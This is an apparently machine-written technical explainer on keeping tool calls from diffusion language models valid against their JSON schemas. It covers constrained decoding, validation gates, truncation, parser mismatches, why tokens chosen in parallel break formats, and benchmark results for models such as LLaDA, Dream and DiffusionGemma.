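# Schema-valid tool calls from diffusion language models: which methods bound what reaches the tool

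## Tool calls, schemas and how diffusion models write text

A large language model produces text. To look up an order, send an email or refund a customer, it needs a program that reads the text and acts on it. The model and the program together are called an agent. An agent usually acts through tool calls, which are structured messages, mostly in the JSON data format, in which the model names a tool and gives its arguments. Because the receiving program can't guess what a garbled message meant, developers define the permitted messages in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values a tool call may contain.

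Most methods for keeping tool calls within their schemas were built for autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on those before it. Diffusion language models instead predict many tokens at once and settle the text over several passes, which can make them several times faster for a single user. Since 2025 they have moved from research prototypes to products that advertise tool use. The existing methods don't work unchanged on diffusion models, and the question is which replacements still keep malformed calls from reaching the tool.

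### One tool call from request to result

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that order 48213 arrived broken. The shop's support agent has a tool named `issue_refund`, which takes an order number, a currency and a reason. Before the model writes anything, the serving software (the program that runs the model and handles requests) puts a description of each tool into the prompt, together with its schema. For the refund tool the schema is:

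```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "integer"},
    "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR"]},
    "reason": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "currency", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` line means that every call must contain all three fields, and the next line forbids any others. NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*, a documentation page for the Dynamo serving framework, requires both lines for tools that a developer marks as strict.

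The model then writes its output, which may mix private reasoning, text for the customer and one or more calls. Each model family wraps its calls differently. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) sets out the format for Google DeepMind's diffusion model: a special opening marker, the word "call", the function name, the arguments in braces and a closing marker. A parser has to find these boundaries and convert the contents into a form that the application understands. A validator then checks the arguments against the tool's schema and accepts or rejects the finished call. If the call passes, the application runs the tool. The serving software appends the result to the conversation, again between markers, and the model continues, perhaps with a message to the customer or another call.

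This set of arguments is valid:

```json
{"order_id":48213,"currency":"EUR","reason":"Arrived broken"}
```

This one is sound JSON but breaks the schema, since pounds are not on the list:

```json
{"order_id":48213,"currency":"GBP","reason":"Arrived broken"}
```

And this one is not JSON at all, because a comma is missing after the currency:

```
{"order_id":48213,"currency":"EUR" "reason":"Arrived broken"}
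```

A strict parser rejects the missing comma, but the pounds get through it and fail at the validator. NVIDIA's *Build Tool-Calling Parsers in Rust with AI Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between syntax errors, such as a call that breaks off halfway through a city name, and semantic errors, such as a well-formed call to a tool that nobody offered. It advises that the parser report semantically wrong calls unchanged. The serving layer then checks whether the tool exists, whether the caller is authorised and whether the arguments fit the schema. A parser that silently corrected the tool's name would hide what the model had generated. Broken-off calls are harder to judge while the output is still streaming, because the rest of the city's name may arrive in the next chunk.

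### How an autoregressive model stays inside the schema

One way to enforce a schema is to check the finished call. Autoregressive systems can also use constrained decoding, which restricts the choice of tokens during generation so that the output fits a grammar or schema.

An autoregressive model defines the probability of a text $x$ of length $L$ as a product over its positions,

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1}).$$

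At each position the network computes a score $z_v$, a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampler draws one token. Constrained decoding steps in between the scores and the draw. An engine translates the schema into a grammar and keeps a state $s$, a record of where in the grammar the text so far has arrived. From the state follows a set $A(s)$ of tokens that may come next. As Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, describe the standard technique, the engine sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them probability zero:

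$$p'(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u\in A(s)}\exp(z_u)}\ \text{ if } v\in A(s),\qquad p'(v)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The sampler draws one token from what is left, the engine advances the state, and the cycle starts again. Here are five draws from the refund call, with simplified tokens and a grammar that permits no spaces between elements and keeps the fields in the schema's order:

| Text so far | What the grammar allows next | Token drawn |
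|---|---|---|
| `{"order_id":` | digits or a minus sign, but no quotation mark | `48213` |
| `…48213` | more digits or a comma, but no closing brace, since two fields are missing | `,` |
| `…48213,` | only the next field name | `"currency":"` |
| `…"currency":"` | `USD` or `EUR` | `EUR` |
| `…"EUR` | only a closing quotation mark | `"` |

Suppose the unconstrained model in the fourth row would give `GBP` a probability of 0.5, `EUR` 0.3, `USD` 0.1 and everything else the remaining 0.1. The mask removes everything except `EUR` and `USD`, whose probabilities are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25. The model can no longer write the invalid call with `GBP`, but the procedure doesn't ensure that `EUR` is the right currency for this customer. The fixed order of fields in the third row also helps the checks for missing and duplicate fields. Dynamo has a setting that permits any order, which NVIDIA warns weakens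 those checks.

A naive implementation of this is slow because the engine must check every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more at every step. *XGrammar* (2024) removed almost all of this delay by sorting tokens in advance. For most tokens, the local grammar rule alone determines whether they are allowed, so the engine only needs to check a small remainder against the full context while the model runs.

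Agents complicate schema enforcement because a request may include dozens or hundreds of tools, and the right schema depends on which tool the model picks. The successor engine, XGrammar-2, lets the model write freely while the engine scans the output for registered tags. When the tag that opens a call to `issue_refund` appears, the engine switches to the refund grammar, then returns to free text once the arguments are complete. It also reuses precomputed masks for any parts that tools' grammars share. Li and colleagues measured grammar compilation more than six times as fast as in earlier engines, with almost no added end-to-end delay. They have built XGrammar-2 into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving systems. vLLM's "guidance" option uses LLGuidance, another engine for the same job.

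A server passes such rules to the engine as structural tags, which specify the marker that opens a constrained stretch, the schema that applies inside it and where it ends. Dynamo switches these tags on by default, but NVIDIA lists many exceptions. A model family whose parser has no tag builder falls back to best-effort parsing, a tool with strict set to "false" gets a relaxed argument schema, and TensorRT-LLM, one of the supported backends, ignores the tags in its default configuration. A deployment can therefore have a grammar engine installed and still send unconstrained calls, which is a good reason to keep the validator at the end.

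The scheme depends on the model writing tokens in order, so that when the engine computes a mask, everything to the left is final and there is exactly one token to choose. A model that chooses many tokens at once meets neither condition.

### Masked diffusion, step by step

A masked diffusion model starts from blank positions and fills them over several steps, many at a time. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA-8B, the model on which much of the later research builds. In training they take a text $x_0$, pick a masking level $t$ between 0 and 1 at random, and replace each token with a mask symbol M with probability $t$. The network sees the damaged text $x_t$ and learns to restore the missing tokens by minimising

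$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i=\mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right].$$

The sum runs over positions one by one. What the network learns is therefore a separate probability distribution for each blank, given everything that is visible on either side of it. For a prompt $p$ and a partly filled text $x^{(t)}$, *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) writes these distributions as

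$$q_i(\cdot)=p_\theta(x_i\mid p,x^{(t)}).$$

This is factorised prediction: each open position has its own distribution, with no account of how the choices fit together.

The user sets the output length and the number of steps, and the model starts with the prompt followed only by masks. In each pass, called a denoising step, the model predicts every masked position, and the sampler keeps some predictions and turns the rest back into masks, which is called remasking. When a step lowers the masking level from $t$ to $s$, the sampler remasks a share $s/t$ of the predictions on average. In theory, it should choose these at random, but Nie and colleagues found it better to keep the predictions with the highest probability and remask the others. In LLaDA-8B's basic procedure, a kept token never changes, and all later predictions are conditioned on it.

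With eight simplified tokens and four steps, the refund call could develop like this, two tokens per step:

```
start   ▢            ▢      ▢             ▢    ▢            ▢        ▢       ▢
step 1  {"order_id": ▢      ▢             ▢    ▢            ▢        ▢       "}
step 2  {"order_id": ▢      ,"currency":" ▢    ","reason":" ▢        ▢       "}
step 3  {"order_id": 48213  ,"currency":" EUR  ","reason":" ▢        ▢       "}
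step 4  {"order_id": 48213  ,"currency":" EUR  ","reason":" Arrived  broken  "}
```

The punctuation and field names come first in this sketch because the schema in the prompt makes them easy to predict. The sampler fills in the end of the call before the middle, and it picks "Arrived" and "broken" in the same step, so neither choice depends on the other.

The number of steps is adjustable. Nie and colleagues used 256 steps for 512 positions in their comparisons, so the sampler fixed two tokens per pass. Using fewer steps produces output faster, but the sampler then chooses more tokens without taking into account the others chosen in the same pass.

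Most models divide the answer into blocks, stretches of positions that the model refines together, and work through the blocks from left to right. The instruction-following version of LLaDA-8B turned out to need this because its training data had many short answers padded with end-of-text tokens. The model was therefore most confident about endings and filled its answers with them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it answered 12.9% correctly when it kept the most confident tokens across the full length. The same rule inside blocks of 32 tokens gave 73.8%, just above the 72.0% of random remasking. Block generation restores some order, since a finished block is fixed before the next one begins, but a refund call of 20 or 30 tokens can fit inside a single block, where the model can fill positions in any order.

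### The models of 2025 and 2026

Dream-7B, a model similar to LLaDA-8B, started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, and received another 580 billion tokens of masked-diffusion training, about a quarter of what LLaDA-8B had needed (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Dream 7B*). It treats the whole response as one stretch, and the user can tune the order of filling from nearly left to right to fully random. Most of the research on format guarantees used LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which are now old and small. Three systems from 2026 show how the technique has developed since.

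| Model | Released | Parameters | Positions refined together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | February 2025 | 8 billion | 32 in the instruction-following version |
| Dream-7B | April 2025 | 7 billion | the whole response |
| Mercury 2 | February 2026 | not published | not published |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | 25.2 billion, 3.8 billion active per token | 256 |
| LLaDA2.2-flash | July 2026 | 100 billion | 32 |

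LLaDA2.2-flash comes from inclusionAI, the developer of the later LLaDA models. The model's technical report dates from July, according to *Diff Diffusion* (2026), a paper on code editing. The model card, inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*, describes it as built for agents, with a 128,000-token context and control tokens that insert or delete positions while a block is still open. Mercury 2 is a closed commercial model from Inception Labs. In *Introducing Mercury 2*, the company's chief executive, Ermon, lists native tool use and "schema-aligned JSON output" as features but does not explain how they work.

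DiffusionGemma is the best documented of the three, though it is not strictly a masked model. Google DeepMind converted it from the autoregressive Gemma 4. Its block, which the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* calls a canvas, starts as 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary instead of blanks. At each step the model predicts all 256 positions. The sampler ranks the predictions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and accepts tokens from the most certain down until their total entropy uses up a small budget. It replaces the rest with new random tokens. An accepted token can still change until its canvas is finished and frozen. The process stops after at most 48 steps, or earlier if the average entropy is very low and the most likely token at every position stays the same for two steps in a row. It takes about 12 steps on average.

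Starting from random noise instead of masks does not remove the factorised prediction. According to the report, the model still chooses the token at each position without knowing what it is choosing at other positions in the same step, which can produce conflicting grammar. In one of the report's demonstrations, the model had to extract a person's details into JSON, with a five-field schema in the prompt. After one pass, most of the object was correct, with an average confidence of 0.83, but the draft contained a stuttered "bakingaking", stray quotation marks and a doubled field name, so no JSON parser would have accepted it. The second pass fixed all of these errors. The result is impressive as a speed comparison, but one successful repair does not guarantee that the model's output will always be valid.

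All five models work on discrete tokens, unlike models that generate continuous vectors and convert them to tokens later. None of them fits a standard serving system without changes. DiffusionGemma was the first diffusion language model that vLLM supported natively, and vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) lists custom sampling at every denoising step among the things that the usual autoregressive path does not provide. Sampling is where a grammar engine has to attach its mask.

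### Why agent builders want them

An agent may call its model dozens of times for one task, and each call waits for the one before. Ermon's main argument for Mercury 2 is that delay in such loops adds up over every step and retry.

In measurements on a single Nvidia H100 chip with one user, DiffusionGemma produces 1,456 tokens per second, against 204 for Gemma 4. Multi-token prediction, in which a helper drafts several tokens ahead and the main model verifies them, raises Gemma 4's speed to 303. With a single request, an autoregressive model spends most of its time loading weights from memory, which it must do for every token. DiffusionGemma is faster because each pass yields about 20 finished tokens but takes only 3.2 times as much processor time, even though it loads more weights and computes on 256 positions. A refund call of 30 tokens would take Gemma 4 about 0.15 seconds without multi-token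 prediction. If DiffusionGemma finished the call in two passes of 13.6 milliseconds, as in the JSON demonstration, it would take less than 0.03 seconds.

Some of this speed advantage disappears under realistic conditions. At around 32 simultaneous requests, the autoregressive model begins to have higher throughput because the chip's computing capacity is already in use. Mercury 2's developer reports 1,009 tokens per second on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, while the DiffusionGemma team estimated between 547 and 600 when it timed the model through a public interface in July 2026. Different hardware or tasks may explain the gap. DiffusionGemma's speed also comes with some loss of quality. It scores 71.5 on the retail part of Tau2-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools to serve simulated customers, while Gemma 4 scores 85.5.

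*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual benchmark for tool calls. The model receives a user's request and a set of functions, and must produce the right call or calls, or none if no function fits. For single requests, BFCL parses the output into a syntax tree and compares the function name and arguments with the accepted answers, so a call can match its schema and still count as wrong. The current version, V4, adds longer tasks with web search and memory, and also tests how sensitive a model is to changes of format (EvalScope, *BFCL-v4*).

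On BFCL-V4, inclusionAI reports 60.8 points for its diffusion model LLaDA2.2-flash and 66.8 for its autoregressive model Ling-2.6-flash. LLaDA2.2-flash generated 704 tokens per second, while Ling-2.6-flash generated 332, even with multi-token prediction on. The diffusion model scored higher on Tau2-bench, 80.3 to 76.4, so its lower BFCL score does not prove that diffusion models are worse at using tools in general. None of these figures distinguishes calls that broke their schema from calls that followed it but were wrong.

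## What it means to bound what reaches a tool

Vendors and researchers use the word "guarantee" for several promises about tool calls. OpenAI's documentation page *Structured Outputs* promises that responses will always match the schema and says developers need not validate them. *Strict tool calling*, from the open-source serving system mistral.rs, promises valid arguments if the model makes a call, but not that it will make one. A method for diffusion models can satisfy one of these guarantees but not another, so each needs its own definition.

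### Bound, validity rate, availability and fidelity

Let $V$ be the set of strings that are valid calls under the schema. Let $Y$ be what reaches the tool after one request, which is either a string or nothing, written $\bot$. A system bounds what reaches the tool if

$$Y\in V\cup\{\bot\}\quad\text{for every prompt, every set of model scores and every random draw.}$$

This definition doesn't involve probability or depend on the model's quality. The bound has to hold even if someone replaces the network's scores with noise.

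The validity rate is the share of calls sent that match the schema:

$$\Pr[Y\in V\mid Y\neq\bot].$$

Researchers estimate how often tool calls match their schemas by running tests. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 2,495 BFCL cases, about 95% of LLaDA2.2's unconstrained outputs and 90% of DiffusionGemma's matched their schemas. With the paper's own constrained decoder, all 2,495 did. Even a perfect score is not a bound, because 2,495 successes are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 0.12%. The case for a bound has to come from how the decoder works. *DConstrain* offers a proof that its compiled grammar allows exactly the same steps as a reference parser.

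Availability is the promise that a valid call will arrive within a stated time, except in a small share $\delta$ of cases:

$$\Pr[Y\in V]\geq 1-\delta.$$

Many things can prevent a call from reaching the tool. The model may refuse the request, which Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* lists as a normal way for a response to end. In a bug report titled *tool_choice*, a vLLM user describes requests to the model GLM-5.2 that ended in a server error or ran until the client timed out, because the grammar did not allow special tokens that the model generates. Diffusion decoders can also fail to produce a call. When Cao and colleagues allowed fields in any order, an optimised version of the earlier decoder DINGO produced 1,779 calls with LLaDA2.2, all valid. It produced none for the other 716 cases because it could not compile their schemas.

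Fidelity means that constraints remove the invalid calls and leave the relative odds of the valid ones alone. If $p$ is the model's own distribution, then for every valid call $y$

$$\Pr[Y=y\mid Y\in V]=\frac{p(y)}{\sum_{v\in V}p(v)}.$$

Cao and colleagues give an example in which a grammar allows only the strings "aa" and "bb", and the model gives "a" a probability of 0.9 at each of two positions. Among valid strings, "aa" should appear with probability $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or 98.8%. A decoder that draws the first letter and then takes whatever the grammar still permits produces "aa" only 90% of the time. Every output is valid, but "bb" appears about eight times as often as it should. For diffusion models, the comparison usually covers a single denoising step, because the distribution over finished texts also depends on the order in which the sampler fills positions.

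The refund tool shows how one of these properties can hold without another. Suppose that for one request the model assigns probability 0.3 to a valid refund in euros, 0.1 to a valid refund in dollars, and 0.6 to invalid calls.

| Between model and tool | Bound | Validity rate | Valid call arrives | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | 40% | 40% | yes |
| A check that passes only valid dollar refunds | yes | 100% | 10% | no |
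| The same check, skipped for 1 request in 1,000 when the server is overloaded | no | 99.4% | 10% | no |
| A check that replaces invalid calls with a stock dollar refund, skipped equally often | no | 99.9% | 99.9% | no |

With nothing between the model and the tool, three quarters of the valid calls are in euros, matching the model's distribution, but most calls are invalid. The dollars-only check does bound what reaches the tool, but it leaves customers who paid in euros without a refund. With the stock refund, a valid call is almost certain to arrive, but it is usually one that nobody asked for, and pounds still get through when the check is occasionally skipped. A plain validator that passes all valid calls and blocks the rest would provide both the bound and fidelity. It would deliver a call on 40% of first attempts, and retries would raise that share.

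### Sampler or gate

A system can enforce the bound inside the sampler, so that the model cannot write an invalid call, or at a gate between model and tool that passes only accepted calls. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a fault that both approaches stopped. In one user's session with the coding agent Pi, Claude Opus 4.8 added invented fields such as `requireUnique` to roughly 20% of its file edits. The edits were usually correct, but Pi's validator rejected the calls and returned them to the model for another attempt. The invented fields disappeared when Ronacher switched on Anthropic's strict mode, which is a form of constrained decoding according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*.

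A bound in the sampler depends on several software components. The compiler must translate the schema correctly, the engine must compute the right masks, and the server must apply them. The parser that extracts the call must read the same syntax that the grammar enforced, which is why NVIDIA builds its structural tags to match its parsers. In a diffusion model, the bound also depends on every routine that can write or change a token, including remasking and editing.

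In vLLM, as in Dynamo, server settings can leave tool arguments unconstrained. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, when the model may choose whether to call a tool, the server constrains arguments only if at least one tool has `strict` set to true and the selected parser supports structural tags. Otherwise it extracts calls from free text. An earlier version of vLLM accepted the `strict` field without an error, so as not to break clients that sent it, but the field had no effect on decoding.

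A gate depends on fewer conditions. Its validator must be correct, the tool must have no other entrance, and nothing may change the call between the validator and the tool. The gate must also fail closed, sending nothing when it has no valid call, even if the validator crashes. If these conditions are met, the bound holds despite any fault in the model, sampler or server settings, for both autoregressive and diffusion models. The drawback is lower availability, since each rejected call requires another attempt or ends in failure. A constrained sampler in front of the gate reduces the number of rejections.

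Validators can also enforce rules that a grammar cannot express. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that, in tests on 9,558 real schemas, validation with feedback to the model covered 95%, compared with as little as 50% for popular constrained decoders. The validation loop typically took one to three seconds longer per schema. OpenAI's advice that developers need not validate seems too relaxed for a tool that moves money, since a final check takes so little time.

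### Output cut off at the token limit

Servers stop a response when it reaches a maximum length. A refund call might end like this:

```
{"currency":"EUR","reason":"Arrived broken","order_id":482
```

The text is not a valid call, even though the grammar allowed every token. At each step, constrained decoding ensures only that some continuation would make the text so far valid. The output belongs to $V$ only if the model finishes the call. NVIDIA therefore keeps its truncation checks even when a grammar constrains decoding.

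Software that closes open brackets makes this case worse. Adding a brace here produces a call that passes the schema and refunds order 482 instead of 48213. No validator can detect the error from the repaired text alone. The gate needs to check why generation stopped, and should discard any call that the token limit or a full context window cut short. Anthropic's interface reports these as two separate stop reasons.

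### Schema features that the engine does not enforce

JSON Schema has many keywords, and no major engine supports all of them. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on schemas from GitHub, Kubernetes and other sources. It distinguishes declared coverage, the share of schemas an engine accepts without an error, from empirical coverage, the share for which the test then produced valid output. No finite test can establish true coverage, which would require the engine to permit every valid output and no invalid ones.

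The table shows their results for function signatures and for GitHub-Hard, a set of 1,240 schemas with 100 to 500 fields each.

| Engine | Function signatures: declared | Function signatures: empirical | GitHub-Hard: declared | GitHub-Hard: empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| No engine | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |

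OpenAI's figures come from its own model and the others from a small Llama model, so they are not directly comparable. Still, OpenAI's engine rejected most of the hard schemas and produced valid output for nearly all of those it accepted, while XGrammar accepted far more and often failed to produce valid output. Some failures were timeouts, and others occurred because the engine was under-constrained, meaning it allowed JSON that the schema forbids. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar had at least one under-constrained failure in 38 of 45 categories, and Guidance in one. An over-constrained engine, which forbids some valid JSON, still bounds what reaches the tool but loses fidelity and may lose availability.

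Newer figures show a similar pattern. Picard, in *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, tested later versions on 5,047 of the benchmark's schemas. XGrammar failed to compile 38 of them, and LLGuidance, the engine behind Guidance, failed to compile 424. Picard then compared which tokens each engine allowed along sample outputs, and counted 3.4 million wrongly allowed tokens for XGrammar and 429 for LLGuidance. LLGuidance blocked 1.5 million valid tokens, while XGrammar blocked about 91,000. Picard's company, .txt, sells a rival engine, which had no errors of either kind. The method detects errors only where engines disagree, and Picard's team decided which departures from the standard counted as intentional. The counts also don't measure how often a model would have chosen those tokens.

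In *STAGE* (2026), a study of converting text to JSON, the XGrammar backend in vLLM compiled 798 of 851 test schemas. The other 53 used keywords such as `multipleOf` or `format`, which can require a string to be a date. Even on the schemas that compiled, turning on the grammar raised the schema validity of Qwen3-4B's output only from 92.1% to 95.2%.

Cao and colleagues compiled 81.4% of the schemas in JSONSchemaBench with LLaDA2.2's tokenizer and 83.3% with DiffusionGemma's. They compiled all of the simpler BFCL schemas. Rejecting an unsupported schema reduces availability but preserves the bound, whereas a compiler that drops an unsupported rule and continues breaks the bound without any visible error, unless a validator that supports the rule checks the result.

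### Text that changes meaning or content after the check

Even a correct validator can accept a call that the tool reads differently. Consider this one:

```json
{"order_id":48213,"currency":"GBP","currency":"EUR","reason":"Arrived broken"}
```

The JSON standard does not settle which of two duplicate fields counts. If a call gives the currency first as pounds and then as euros, a validator whose parser keeps the last value approves euros, while a tool whose parser keeps the first receives pounds. Software can also disagree about numbers. JSON Schema counts `48213.0` as an integer, but a tool written in Go may reject it. JavaScript reads the order number 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, because its ordinary numbers cannot represent every integer of that size.

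The set $V$ therefore has to be defined by what the tool's parser reads. One safe design parses the call once, rejects duplicate fields and numbers outside a safe range, and passes the parsed object directly to the tool. Cao and colleagues block duplicate fields in the sampler, where their decoder records which fields the model has already written.

Repair steps can also undo a check. Ronacher examined the minified code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that it accepts alternative field names, converts types, fixes broken Unicode and silently drops unknown fields. Such repairs are compatible with a bound if a validator checks the repaired call, but if they run after the last validation, the tool receives unchecked text. Ronacher suspects that lenient clients also affect training, because training does little to discourage malformed calls if the model is rewarded despite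 them. This is a hypothesis about a closed training process, but it would explain why the newer Claude models he tested added invented fields when older ones did not.

A diffusion model can also change the call itself after the check, since DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.2 can revise text until the canvas or block containing it is finished. Suppose that after the ninth denoising step the draft contains a valid refund for order 48213, and the application runs it. In the tenth step the model changes the number to 48218. The shop has refunded an order that does not appear in the final output, and running the final call would refund a second one. If the application instead validates the draft and reads the text again later, the model could change `EUR` to `GBP` in between, and the new value would not be validated.

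A tool call needs a commit point, after which no component can change its text. The system must freeze the call, then validate it, and then send exactly what it validated. With an autoregressive model, the system can commit the call as soon as its closing marker appears. With a block diffusion model, it can commit a call that spans two blocks only when the second block freezes. If a 30-token refund call sits in a 256-token canvas, the system may have to wait for the whole canvas to freeze, unless the sampler can freeze the call's positions early.

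## Why tokens chosen in parallel break a format

A diffusion model can write a malformed call even when its prediction for every position is sensible. In each denoising step, the sampler draws each token independently from the distribution for its position, so it can combine tokens from different valid calls into an invalid one. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) illustrates this with two-character numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid. If they are equally likely, a perfectly trained model assigns "1" and "." a probability of one half each at both positions. Sampling the positions independently then produces "1.", ".1", "11" and ".." equally often, so a quarter of the outputs are "..", which is not a number. An autoregressive model avoids this because it predicts the second character based on the first.

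### A closing quote and a closing brace

The end of the refund call has the same structure. Suppose the sampler has fixed everything up to `"reason":"Arrived broken` and two positions remain open. Suppose also that the model's vocabulary has a single token for a quotation mark followed by a brace, so that the call can end in three ways:

| End of the call | Tokens in the two positions | Probability |
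|---|---|---|
| `Arrived broken"}` | `"` and `}` | 0.4 |
| `Arrived broken."}` | `.` and `"}` | 0.3 |
| `Arrived broken!"}` | `!` and `"}` | 0.3 |

Even a network that has learned these probabilities exactly outputs a separate distribution for each position. For the first position it gives `"` 0.4 and the two punctuation marks 0.3 each. For the second it gives `}` 0.4 and `"}` 0.6. Independent draws form a valid ending $0.4\times0.4+0.6\times0.6$, or 52%, of the time. The other 48% contain either two quotation marks in a row, as in `Arrived broken""}`, or a string that never closes, as in `Arrived broken.}`. Taking the most likely token at each position breaks the call every time, because it combines `"` with `"}`.

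More training can't fix this. Hersche, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, call the assumption behind separate draws conditional token independence, and they prove that it puts a floor under the training loss. Even the best possible model loses, at every step, the total correlation of the tokens it predicts separately:

$$\sum_i H[x^i\mid x_t]-H[x\mid x_t].$$

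Here $x_t$ is the current draft, $x$ is the next one, $x^i$ is its token at position $i$, and $H$ is the entropy. In the refund example, the first position has an entropy of 1.57 bits, the second has 0.97, and the pair together has 1.57, so the model loses 0.97 bits of information about which closing token goes with the first choice. If only one position is open, the sum has a single term and the model loses nothing.

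*PIG* (Fruytier, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a sentence in which one blank could be "dog" or "cat" and another "barks" or "meows". A parallel sampler, filling both at once, writes "dog meows". A reader can still follow a sentence with that mistake, but a parser stops at the first stray quotation mark. Hersche and colleagues show an example from real code in which Dream-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote "problem" where the program needed "(list", although the right token was among its three most likely candidates.

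### Why masking each position does not help

An autoregressive grammar engine blocks forbidden tokens before each draw. A similar mask could be used here, allowing a token at an open position only if it occurs there in at least one valid call. This mask would allow `"`, `.` and `!` at the first position, and `}` and `"}` at the second. It would remove none of the candidates, so 48% of the draws would still fail.

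Drawing tokens separately can break any format whose parts depend on one another. Let $A_i$ be the set of tokens that the mask allows at position $i$. Separate draws can produce every combination in $A_1\times A_2\times\dots\times A_L$. If the masks allow every valid call, this product contains $V$, the set of valid calls. It equals $V$ only if $V$ is itself such a product, meaning that the choice at one position never affects what another may hold. In JSON, one choice often does affect another, so the product also contains invalid calls.

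Tighter masks can restore the bound but reduce fidelity. If the engine allows only `"` at the first position and only `}` at the second, every call is valid, but the 60% of calls that should end in a full stop or an exclamation mark can no longer occur. Alternatively, the sampler could fix one token at a time, with the engine computing a new mask after each. This prevents conflicts between simultaneous draws, but it also removes the speed that people use diffusion models for.

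### How small conflict rates add up

A call contains many couplings, places where two or more tokens have to agree. Each opening quotation mark needs a closing one, each field name needs a colon and a value of the right type, and the last field must not have a comma after it. Suppose a call has twenty couplings and each fails independently 0.5% of the time. The share of valid calls is then

$$0.995^{20}\approx 0.905.$$

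If an agent makes ten such calls in one task, all ten are well formed only 37% of the time. For 99.9% of calls to be valid, each coupling could fail at most about once in 20,000 draws. Real conflicts are not independent, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

The risk grows with the number of tokens the sampler fixes in one pass. When Dang and Ermon cut the denoising steps from 256 to 16 on BFCL's simple cases, which offer the model a single function, the unconstrained accuracy of both LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B dropped sharply.

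Samplers try to limit the damage by selecting which tokens to fix together. Fruytier and colleagues sort the existing rules by whether they look at confidence or at dependence. Fast-dLLM, a popular add-on that speeds up existing diffusion models, uses confidence and fixes every token whose probability exceeds a threshold. A variant of it, described in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, takes the largest group of $K$ tokens for which

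$$(K+1)(1-c)<\gamma,$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability in the group and $\gamma$ a setting. With $\gamma=1$ there is a short argument for the rule. The chance that all $K$ tokens are right together is at least $1-K(1-c)$, and any other combination has a probability of at most $1-c$. The chosen group is therefore the likeliest combination whenever $(K+1)(1-c)<1$. To fix nine tokens at once, each would need a probability above 0.9.

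The most likely combination can still be invalid, however, if the model assigns high probability to a wrong field name. The argument also depends on the separate distributions all deriving from one coherent joint distribution, which training does not guarantee. Dependence-based rules estimate which positions influence each other, often from the model's attention weights, and avoid fixing those positions in the same step. Fruytier and colleagues train a small add-on network of about 2 million parameters to predict where a parallel step would differ from writing the same tokens one by one. Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce the output of one-by-one decoding, including its format errors. All of these rules can raise the validity rate, but none bounds what reaches the tool.

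### What Lu and colleagues measured in January 2026

*The Bitter Lesson*, by Lu and colleagues, gives the most pessimistic evidence on diffusion models and tool calls. It compares four diffusion models with two autoregressive models of similar size on 758 cases from BFCL's third version, with up to 50 drawn from each category. The diffusion models are LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B, Fast-dLLM v2 (a 7-billion-parameter model converted from the autoregressive Qwen2.5, separate from the add-on of nearly the same name) and dLLM-Var (a version of LLaDA-8B fine-tuned to stop at the right length). The table gives the percentage of cases each model got right. The "live" cases are requests that users of the benchmark contributed.

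| Model | Single-turn, not live | Single-turn, live | Multi-turn | Call needed | No call needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (autoregressive) | 87.5 | 78.0 | 12.5 | 94.4 | 68.0 | 57.8 |
| Ministral-8B (autoregressive) | 49.8 | 60.0 | 4.0 | 66.7 | 58.0 | 39.5 |
| dLLM-Var | 35.0 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 44.4 | 63.0 | 28.0 |
| LLaDA-8B | 23.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 56.0 | 19.4 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 99.0 | 15.0 |
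| Dream-7B | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 77.0 | 13.6 |

The overall column overstates how well the worst models did. Fast-dLLM v2 scored 99% on requests that needed no call, but Lu and colleagues attribute this to its many incorrect calls, which the benchmark counted as declining to act. All the models did poorly on multi-turn cases, and even Qwen3-8B solved only one in eight. The single-turn columns are the most informative about format, and they show a wide gap between the two kinds of model.

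Lu and colleagues also sorted the single-turn failures by type. The most common errors for both kinds of model were malformed structure and wrong parameters or values. Diffusion models produced more malformed structure, except for LLaDA-8B, which more often left out parameters or values. The paper calls the structural errors JSON schema errors, although its prompt, taken unchanged from BFCL, specifies Python-style calls.

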